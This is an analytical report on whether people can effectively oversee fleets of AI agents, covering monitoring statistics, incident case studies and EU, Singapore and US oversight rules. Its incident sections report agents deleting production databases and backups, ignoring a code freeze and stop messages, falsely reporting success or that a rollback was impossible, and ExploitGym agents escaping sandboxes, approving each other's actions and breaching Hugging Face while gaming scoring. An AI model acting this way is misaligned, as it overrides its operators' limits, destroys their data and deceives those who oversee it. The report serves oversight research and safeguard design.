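Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents wrote in a week. They converted the output tokens to words, assuming 0.75 words per token, and divided by a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of staff.

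| Group | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Non-technical staff as a whole would need about half the work week to read their agents' output. Engineers and researchers couldn't finish reading theirs even if they read for all 168 hours of the week. An engineer who spent a 40-hour work week reading would get through less than a tenth of it.

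Nobody needs to read everything the agents produce. Some of it will be code that a test can check, or early attempts that the agents themselves replaced. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed, and checking a contract or a calculation against its source will be far slower. An engineer's control over her agents therefore depends on how well she, or software, selects the small part that she reads.

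The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", or managing agents rather than doing the task itself, rose from 10% to 22%. In the infrastructure group it is 29%. Some employees have set up an agent to sort other agents' requests, and some give their agents performance reviews.

These percentages are rough because an automatic classifier produced them from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. They count sessions, not hours, and they cover very different activities. Writing a plan for a group of agents sets limits in advance, a dashboard helps an operator notice trouble, and documenting a working method may do neither. The rise to 22% shows that managing agents takes work, but not that employees are overseeing them better. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown, and that is time away from the agents.

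### Whether more output means more errors

Engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) to the company's code in August 2026 as in December 2025. To find out how much of this increase came from agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. They dated adoption to the first month in which an engineer used agents at least five times, and compared each engineer's output before and after that month, adjusting for changes that affected everyone at the same time. Output rose considerably after adoption.

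The researchers acknowledge that engineers were not randomly assigned a month to start using agents. An engineer may well start using them in the month she begins a project that needs a lot of new code, when she would have written more code even without them.

The comparison of quality is more careful. The researchers compared agent-written code with handwritten code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same part of the codebase. Colleagues deleted or reversed the two kinds equally often. Differences between engineers or folders therefore can't explain the result, though people may still give agents the easier tasks within a folder.

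An equal rate of reversals can still mean many more errors. If engineers reverse 2 changes in 100 and the number of changes grows fivefold, they reverse five times as many, and someone has to find each of them. Engineers also reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. When code arrives faster than people can read it, some faults may go unnoticed for longer, and the rate of reversals would then stay flat or even fall.

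*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled their pull requests, and the share later reverted didn't rise. The steady share is good news for the firm if its reviewers were still finding faults as reliably as before.

People still take part in most of this work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. Anthropic judged in August that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development and did none of it fully autonomously. These figures show that a person was involved, which may mean anything from redesigning the change to typing one sentence of instructions.

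None of these studies both varied the number of agents per person and counted the errors people caught. The drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell gave every participant four aircraft, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave everyone three browser tasks. A direct test would randomly assign people to one, three, six or twelve agents, plant the same errors in the agents' work, and compare how many each group found and how quickly. The test would also need to last long enough for people to get tired.

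Until somebody does this, the best clue is the time people need. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who caught a silent error spent 10.8 minutes on the task, and people who missed it spent 5.8. A reviewer who handles five such tasks an hour has time to work at the slower pace. If her agents deliver ten an hour, she can spend only six minutes on each if she is to review them all, about as long as the people who missed the error spent. Hurrying may not have caused them to miss it, since better programmers may have chosen to look longer.

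### Agents that manage other agents

An operator can oversee more agents by putting one in charge of the others. This agent, called an orchestrator, splits a task into parts, starts a helper agent for each part, collects the results and reports back. Suppose a company wants to know which of its 200 supplier contracts will renew automatically next quarter. The orchestrator gives 20 contracts to each of ten helpers. Each helper writes 20,000 words of notes, and the orchestrator condenses all the notes into a 500-word summary.

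Reading all the notes at 250 words a minute would take more than 13 hours, while reading the summary takes two minutes. The fan-out formula from robotics counts the whole group as a single machine with a short interaction time, so by that formula one operator could run dozens of such groups.

The drawback is that the operator sees only what the orchestrator passes on. For example, a helper might be unable to read eight scanned contracts and assume that they have the company's standard terms. If the helper mentions this in its notes but the orchestrator leaves it out, the operator reads that the agents have reviewed all 200 contracts. An orchestrator can also answer a helper's question itself, so even when the helper asks before acting, as it should, the question may never reach a person.

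Summaries can be wrong even with only one agent. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent was asked to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test it had failed to convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests.

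Even a 2% rate of false reports matters when an orchestrator summarizes many of them. If each of 20 helpers independently had a 2% chance of misreporting its work, the chance of at least one false report would be 33%. The orchestrator might notice the false report by comparing it with the others, or it might repeat it in a shorter and more confident form.

Full records help only if people can understand them. Reid and colleagues list failures of multi-agent systems, including messages between agents that gradually become unintelligible to people and oversight that reaches capacity before people can intervene. They also contrast software, where programs can test the results, with legal work, which needs a qualified person's judgement. A company that has run fifty coding agents successfully under one engineer therefore has little reason to expect the same success with fifty agents reviewing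 contracts.

Some of what a summary omits is easy to recover. Ordinary software could check whether each of the 200 files produced any readable text, which would have exposed the eight scans. The operator could also check a few contracts herself. If she picks 10 at random, she has about a one in three chance of including at least one of the eight, and if she picks 50, about a 90% chance. Random checks are good at finding frequent mistakes but of little use against a single disastrous action, which a sample will probably miss and which may be irreversible by the time she looks.

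### How Anthropic monitors its own fleet

No group of people could supervise 30,000 agents directly, so Anthropic has software do most of the supervision. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), the company measures oversight because agents now hand dozens of separate tasks to helpers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the safeguards on internal use into two groups. Blocking measures apply before an action takes effect and include sandboxes, classifiers that can stop an action, and reviews of proposed code changes. Monitoring after the fact consists of reviewing the record of what agents have done.

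The delay before a review matters more for a fleet than for one agent. Suppose a mistake in a shared instruction makes every agent delete one useful file a minute. If a person intervenes after ten minutes, a single agent will have deleted ten files, while a fleet of 30,000 will have deleted 300,000.

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and that people reviewed about 50 cases a week. The 100% figure means that a monitor examined every action on the systems in the count. If an employee ran an agent outside those systems, its actions would be missing from both the monitored actions and the total, so they would not lower the percentage.

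The 0.002% is 20 actions in every million. The same rate fits very different situations, so it doesn't necessarily mean that very little goes wrong.

| Harmful actions per million | Share the monitor catches | Harmless actions blocked | Total blocked | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0 | 20 | 1,980 |

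These rows are invented, and the last one is probably far too pessimistic. But we can't use the published rate to distinguish between them, because it includes only what the monitor detected.

In Anthropic's test on its own employees' work, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or 4,000 in a million. The fleet's monitors blocked 20 actions in a million, including any they were right to block. They must therefore either target much rarer behavior than auto mode does or require much stronger evidence before blocking. Either choice is sensible when every false alarm interrupts somebody's work, but a monitor that requires stronger evidence will usually miss more harmful actions.

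Interpreting the rate requires knowing what share of harmful actions the monitors catch. Engineers can measure this by planting known faults. If they plant 200 and the monitors catch 150, the catch rate is 75%. If all 20 blocked actions in a million were truly harmful, the real total would then be about 27, with 7 getting through. This estimate is reliable only if the planted faults resemble real ones, since a monitor may catch the kinds of failure its designers thought of and miss the rest. PyTorchKR's summary lists two requirements for outside verification: a published detection rate for known faults and independent attempts to defeat the monitors.

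In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor such figures and report incidents. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. A published catch rate from METR would be more informative than another month of low block rates.

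The people who do the 50 human reviews a week also have a different job from the one Olsen and Goodrich had in mind when they worked out fan-out for robots. They look at about one case a week for every 600 agents running at a given moment. They supervise the monitors, which supervise the agents. Effective control of the fleet then depends mostly on whether the monitors can detect a harmful action and whether somebody at the company can quickly halt a large part of the fleet when they do.

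### Limiting swarms or automating their supervision

In September 2026, Tom Davenport, a professor who writes about technology in business, proposed outlawing large swarms of agents. The opposite response is to allow them but have software supervise the agents, since people can't watch so many.

A limit on the number of agents works even if nobody understands what they are doing and every monitor is faulty. It keeps thousands of agents from making the same mistake at once. It can also keep a fleet small enough for its staff to handle, which is why Zoox withdraws robotaxis when its remote assistants are too busy.

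But it is hard to say what such a law would count. Jellyfish counts sessions and can't detect helpers, while Wilmers and colleagues include the helpers' hours, so an orchestrator with fifty helpers might count as one agent or 51. A company could also give the work of fifty agents to one agent that runs fifty ordinary programs. The number of agents is also a poor guide to danger. A thousand agents that read scientific papers and write notes can do little harm, whereas the clean-up agent destroyed the billing records by itself.

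The first argument for automated supervision is that people do the job badly. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post from the software vendor Unless, argues that people learn to treat approval prompts as a queue to clear, and that someone should instead set a boundary in advance for the system to enforce. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers supports at least the claim about approval prompts. Software also checks each agent equally thoroughly, even when there are thirty thousand.

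Even so, a fixed error rate does more damage as the fleet grows. The expected number of dangerous actions that get past the supervisor each day is

missed = *N* × *a* × *p* × *m*

where *N* is the number of agents, *a* is how many actions each takes in a day, *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, and *m* is the share of those that the supervisor misses. Suppose each agent takes 500 actions a day, one in a thousand is dangerous, and the supervisor misses 11%. With 100 agents, between five and six dangerous actions get through each day. With 30,000 agents, 1,650 do. To keep the number where it was, the company would need a supervisor that misses 300 times fewer, or agents that propose 300 times fewer dangerous actions.

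The mistakes a supervisor misses may also be correlated. If the agents and their supervisor share a blind spot, the same mistake can get through thousands of times.

Davenport's proposal would reduce *N*, and a better classifier reduces *m*. Narrow permissions and sandboxes reduce *p* and also make the remaining mistakes less harmful, an effect the formula leaves out. A general ban on large swarms would stop much harmless work, because it would be based only on *N*. It is easier to defend a cap on how many agents may do something irreversible, such as deleting backups or sending money. The operator could raise the cap once an outside test had measured how much the supervisor misses.

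## How operators lost control they formally held

Since July 2025, several operators have published accounts of agents doing damage that somebody had the authority to stop. In each case, a condition for effective control was missing: the power to change what the agent was doing, knowledge, attention, the will to step in, or time.

These accounts can't show how often agents fail, because they come from people who noticed a loss and chose to make it public, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. They probably over-represent sudden failures too. People share the story of a founder whose database disappears in seconds, whereas a shop whose agent has refused valid refunds for months may not know it has a problem.

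### A token with more power than its owner knew

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent had deleted the live database that the company's customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

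The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also let its holder delete live data. In nine seconds, a single request erased the database and the backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

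PocketOS was entitled to stop the agent or cancel the token at any time. Nobody could have done either in the nine seconds the agent took to delete the production database, but the company had lost control well before that. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, it had not realised that the token allowed this kind of access, and an operator can't restrict access she doesn't know she has granted. Railway's engineers presumably knew what the tokens could do but not where PocketOS kept one, while PocketOS knew where the token was but not what it could do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between the programmers of a weapon and its commanders.

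Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports 30 hours of chaos at the company. Its staff rebuilt what they could by hand, and Crane and Railway later said the data had been recovered.

The Verge advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot's own explanation. A model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence. But the facts that matter most for control are the token's permissions, the missing confirmation step and the location of the backups, and these don't depend on the model's explanation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane gave these facts more weight than the model's decisions. A token that could manage only domains would have prevented the loss even if the agent had behaved the same way.

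### An instruction that did not bind

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosted the app and its database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted the production database anyway. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

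Lemkin was entitled to forbid changes and had clearly done so. But his freeze existed only as text for the model to read, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. Software outside the model can make an action impossible by denying permission, whereas an instruction only makes it less likely. The condition that failed was causal power, because Lemkin's order did not reliably limit what the agent could do.

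The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but when he tried one, it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have left a working control unused and lost data he could still recover. Operators therefore need to learn what they can undo from a source other than the agent that did the damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code. Both measures restrict what the agent can do instead of relying on instructions. Nine months later, PocketOS had a similar separation, but its agent crossed from staging into production using a token that worked in both. Separating environments helps only if their credentials are also separate.

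### A stop command that did not take effect

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had an agent called OpenClaw running on a computer at home. In February 2026 she asked it to go through her email, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. The agent started deleting emails without waiting. Yue sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program. By then it had removed hundreds of emails.

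Most of the conditions for control held. Yue noticed the problem at once, understood it and badly wanted to stop it, and the intervention window stayed open as long as there were emails left to save. But she lacked causal power while she was away from her computer. Her phone let her send messages to the model, but a message saying "stop" is only more text for the model to process. She could end the program without the model's cooperation, but only at the computer.

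Yue thought the agent had lost her original instruction because the inbox was so large. When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in at once, the software condenses the older parts, and this apparently removed the order to wait for approval. She had used the same set-up for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. If her explanation is correct, that trial could not have revealed the fault, because the small inbox never filled the model's context. Her explanation covers why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored the later messages.

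The evidence is one person's post with screenshots, and the loss was small, since people can usually recover deleted email for a while. The same weakness would matter far more in an agent that sends payments. Yue would have had the control she thought she had if a button on her phone had ended the program or cut off its access to the mailbox.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The largest incident so far took place during a safety test. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

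About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Around 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for its live service and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents throughout, and its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

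| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team observed an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the package server | A security tool raised an alert; staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
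| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Security staff found the compromise and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access, without knowing whose agents they were |
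| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations; a day later it linked its agents to the intrusion |

*After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an early report in The Decoder, said OpenAI took a week or more to realise what had happened. According to the later timeline, OpenAI realised nine days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers and nearly eight weeks after agents were first seen internally exchanging messages. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack by cutting the agents off, and OpenAI's right to stop its own agents had played no part.

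OpenAI's staff collectively had most of the important facts, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests had only some of them. One team had seen the agents' message board in May, and the staff who investigated on 27 June also knew about it. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They fixed the server and let the tests resume, and the agents had a new board within about a day.

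Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the decision on 27 June not to stop the run. In hindsight it was a mistake, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It was probably harder to judge at the time, since an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to probe software, and an alert about probing may have looked like the test working as planned.

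#### Approval from other agents

Some of the agents paused before doing something they had no authority to do, but they asked each other for permission instead of asking a person. One agent noted in its written reasoning that its instructions did not cover real outside systems, and it waited. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The agents also developed conventions for holds and vetoes, so they had an approval process much like those that companies use, but with no person taking part.

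METR found that over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack joined it, even though agents recognised that it was outside their task. A few agents declined to join.

The tests contributed to the loss of control. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that a faked solution would pass. Many tried to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include. OpenAI now wants to reward models for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken, which would give agents an acceptable way to give up.

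#### Speed and a weekend

Once the agents could run code on one machine at Hugging Face, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They did most of this over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later analysis, counts 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds over the shortest approval prompts. At that rate, a person would have needed 34 hours to read that Saturday's actions.

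Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that used AI to combine separate warning signs. However, the summary of the company's later analysis says that several systems raised alerts that nobody connected or gave enough priority while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the software made the connection late. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

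Hugging Face could not ask the agents' operator to stop them, because it did not know who the operator was. Shi and DiFranzo warn that people affected by an agent may be unable to trace or challenge what it did, even when its operator has a complete record. Only one of the 63 documents they examined clearly described a way for affected people to do so. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation can reach every agent from those that cross organisational boundaries, in which nobody can reach them all. OpenAI's test started as the first kind and became the second without anybody deciding that it should.

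#### The repair

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of its monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result makes the monitor look better than it is. An alert also doesn't stop anything by itself, as the 27 June alert showed.

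Under a new rule that addresses the second problem, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it then expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The total of one hour is much shorter than the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face. More importantly, the rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, whereas in June the run continued.

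Stopping everything also took time. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but they found another version and shut it down on 29 July. In August the company was still building tools to let staff halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

Most of the public information about who knew what comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation, conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, lasted six days on site and was unpaid, apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The evidence is therefore stronger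 about the agents' conduct than about the company's.

The incident is also weak evidence of how ordinary products behave. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were over a hundred times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Another test went wrong in the same month. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said this incident was separate from its own.

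The institute had the authority to end the test or disconnect it from the internet. It left the connection on, which made actions against outsiders possible, so it depended on the model to distinguish the exercise from the real world and act accordingly.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute's own account, reports a replay of the scenario in which the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. This is close to a direct test of whether an agent tracks the relevant facts, and the model failed it. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Asking an agent whether it understands a limit therefore doesn't show an operator that the agent will respect it.

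Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Anthropic described the original conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". The same conduct would have stayed inside the test if the internet had been simulated, or if a person had had to approve anything leaving the test.

### When an organisation can no longer afford to stop

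Control can also disappear slowly, without an incident. Suppose an insurer employs 100 people to settle 2,000 claims a day. It brings in agents, and after two years it has ten people left, who check unusual cases. The managers can still switch the agents off. But ten people can settle only 200 claims a day, so each day without agents adds 1,800 to the backlog. The company has promised decisions within a week, and hiring and training 90 people would take months. Some of the remaining ten may never have settled an ordinary claim.

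The managers have kept their causal power, and the stop button works. What weakens is their willingness to press it. If a pause costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* when an alarm is real, then pausing is worthwhile only if

probability that the alarm is real > *C* / *L*

If the possible loss is $1 million and a pause costs $10,000, managers need to be only 1% sure of the loss to justify stopping the agents. If the pause costs $400,000, they need to be 40% sure. The agents keep running while managers gather that much evidence. Operators who depend more on their agents therefore use less of the intervention window, even when the agents and the stop button are the same.

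After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused a type of training for its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI did stop despite this, which is evidence against the strong version of the argument. But it paused models under development, not the agents its employees use for their daily work, which might be harder to give up. OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue doesn't mention cost.

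Some evidence supports the other parts of the argument. The colonoscopy study suggests that skills can fade, and Anthropic's ratio of agent hours to employee hours roughly indicates how much work would stop without agents. Neither shows that an organisation can no longer operate without its agents.

The clearest documented dependence on AI is among people who investigate agents. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work it says would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face completed the analysis only because it could run another model on its own computers.

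METR says its investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the agents in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. An organisation that had to switch off all its AI systems after an incident like this might also lose the quickest way to find out what they had done.

The rest is argument, including the warning in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about essential services that depend on AI. None of the incidents above was of that kind. Such cases would also be hard to find, because a manager who doubts an agent but decides that stopping it would be too disruptive has no reason to publish a report. The mechanism is plausible, and ordinary software already creates similar dependence. Crane writes that some of PocketOS's customers "literally cannot operate their businesses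 without us". But there isn't yet good evidence of how many organisations are in this position with AI agents.

An organisation can find out how much it depends on its agents by switching them off for a day and recording what stops. The trial causes some disruption, but far less than finding out during an emergency would.

### Conditions, cases and measures

The last column lists measures that would probably have helped, but this is a judgement because nobody can rerun the incidents with those measures in place.

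| Condition that failed | Case | Measure that would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the agent could reach | PocketOS, April 2026 | A token limited to web domains; backups that the token could not delete |
| Power to enforce an instruction | Replit, July 2025 | No permission to change the production database during the freeze |
| Knowledge of what could be undone | Replit, July 2025 | A restore option that the user can see and use without asking the agent |
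| Power to stop the agent | Yue's email agent, February 2026 | A control on the phone that ends the program or cuts off the mailbox |
| Knowledge among the people in charge | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Monitoring of every evaluation; one team that receives all reports of agents breaking their limits |
| Time to step in | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | A pause by default when staff cannot explain an alert; serious alerts that reach a person at weekends |
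| Tracking of the relevant facts | UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | A simulated internet, or a person's approval for anything that leaves the test |
| Willingness to use the power to stop | Dependence on agents (mostly argued) | Regular trial shutdowns; enough trained staff to keep essential work going |

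## Laws and rules that require a human overseer

In all of these incidents, somebody was formally in charge of the agent. Laws on AI often require such a person, but it matters a good deal whether they also require evidence that the person can do the job.

### What Article 14 requires

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that put such systems on the market) must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. An overseer has to be able to:

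- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or something similar.

The list covers knowledge, attention and power, but it doesn't mention how much time an overseer needs or whether she has a reason to ignore problems. Requiring awareness of a bias is also a weak safeguard, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most of the silent errors despite a warning.

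A separate provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers (the organisations that use the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two provisions. A provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, but they argue that nothing clearly obliges the deployer to implement the specified measures. That may be too pessimistic, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. It also mentions their freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures", which assumes that they will implement them. Laux and Ruschemeier,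 in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also describe responsibility as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers.

### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Most coding and purchasing agents aren't used for any of these. But Gardhouse and colleagues report that under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's other materials suggest such uses.

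Article 14 does not apply yet. Its obligations were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a new model counts as a significant change, an agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months could lose this exemption quickly.

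The same amendments softened a related duty, so companies must now help their staff understand AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty to give overseers the necessary competence remains.

The provider's technical documentation must demonstrate that the design allows effective oversight, so naming an overseer is not enough to satisfy Article 14. But the article doesn't set a share of errors that an overseer must catch or require the provider to test the system with real overseers. Even its strictest clause sets no standard for results. It requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a biometric identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

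### Singapore's framework and US standards

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and the current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the government's media and technology agency. IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. If no supervisor is reachable, the software should refuse the action by default.

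Unlike Article 14, IMDA's framework covers whether oversight keeps working. IMDA tells organisations to audit their oversight regularly by measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean that reviewers are approving actions by reflex.

These measures can raise a suspicion but can't confirm it or rule it out. A rejection rate, like the interruption rate for Claude Code, doesn't show what share of the errors people caught, so an auditor also has to know which actions were wrong.

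The United States is at an earlier stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, launched an initiative on agents on 17 February 2026 (Werner, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*). NIST's *Announcing the “AI Agent Standards Initiative” for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026) says the initiative aims for secure agents that people can adopt with confidence. A request for information, open until 9 March, covered human supervision, escalation and accountability, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies and regulators may later adopt any resulting standards, but the request does not require anyone to appoint an overseer.

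| Rule | Whom it binds | Must an overseer exist? | Must anyone show that oversight works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The design must allow for one | Providers must document that the design allows effective oversight; no required detection rate |
| EU, Article 26 | Deployers of the same systems, from the same dates | Yes | No, but overseers need competence, training, authority and support |
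| Singapore's framework | Nobody; it is guidance | Recommended, mainly for risky or unusual actions | Regular audits recommended, using indirect measures |
| US standards initiative | Nobody | No | No |

### Green's objection and the reply

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) surveyed about 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight required, and that the policies legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

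Evidence for the first flaw comes from several fields. Walter (2023), in a brief on the draft AI Act, cites an online experiment in which participants could neither identify an algorithm's incorrect recommendations nor improve on them. In most such studies, a person receives a single recommendation, which is easier to check than an agent's long series of actions. The studies of coding agents and approval prompts suggest that the problem also occurs with agents.

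Because of the second flaw, a requirement for oversight can leave people worse off than no rule at all. Suppose a city is considering software that accuses people of benefit fraud, and 10% of its accusations are wrong. The city would never let the software act alone, but buys it because an official will review each accusation. Of 5,000 accusations, 500 are wrong, and the officials overturn 100 of those. The other 400 people face false accusations that they would have avoided if the city had rejected the software.

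Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. Walter similarly wants human monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in that particular case.

Defenders of these rules can reply that an overseer is useful even if she misses many errors. Someone named as accountable for a system has a reason to demand a better screen, fewer cases or a different product, and the vendor has a reason to meet those demands. Naming an overseer also lets others know whom to warn, which might have helped OpenAI's teams before the attack on Hugging Face.

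This reply is right about incentives only if the named person can act on them. An overseer who can refuse a badly designed system strongly influences its design. If she can only approve or reject what the system produces, she becomes responsible for it without being able to improve it.

### The moral crumple zone

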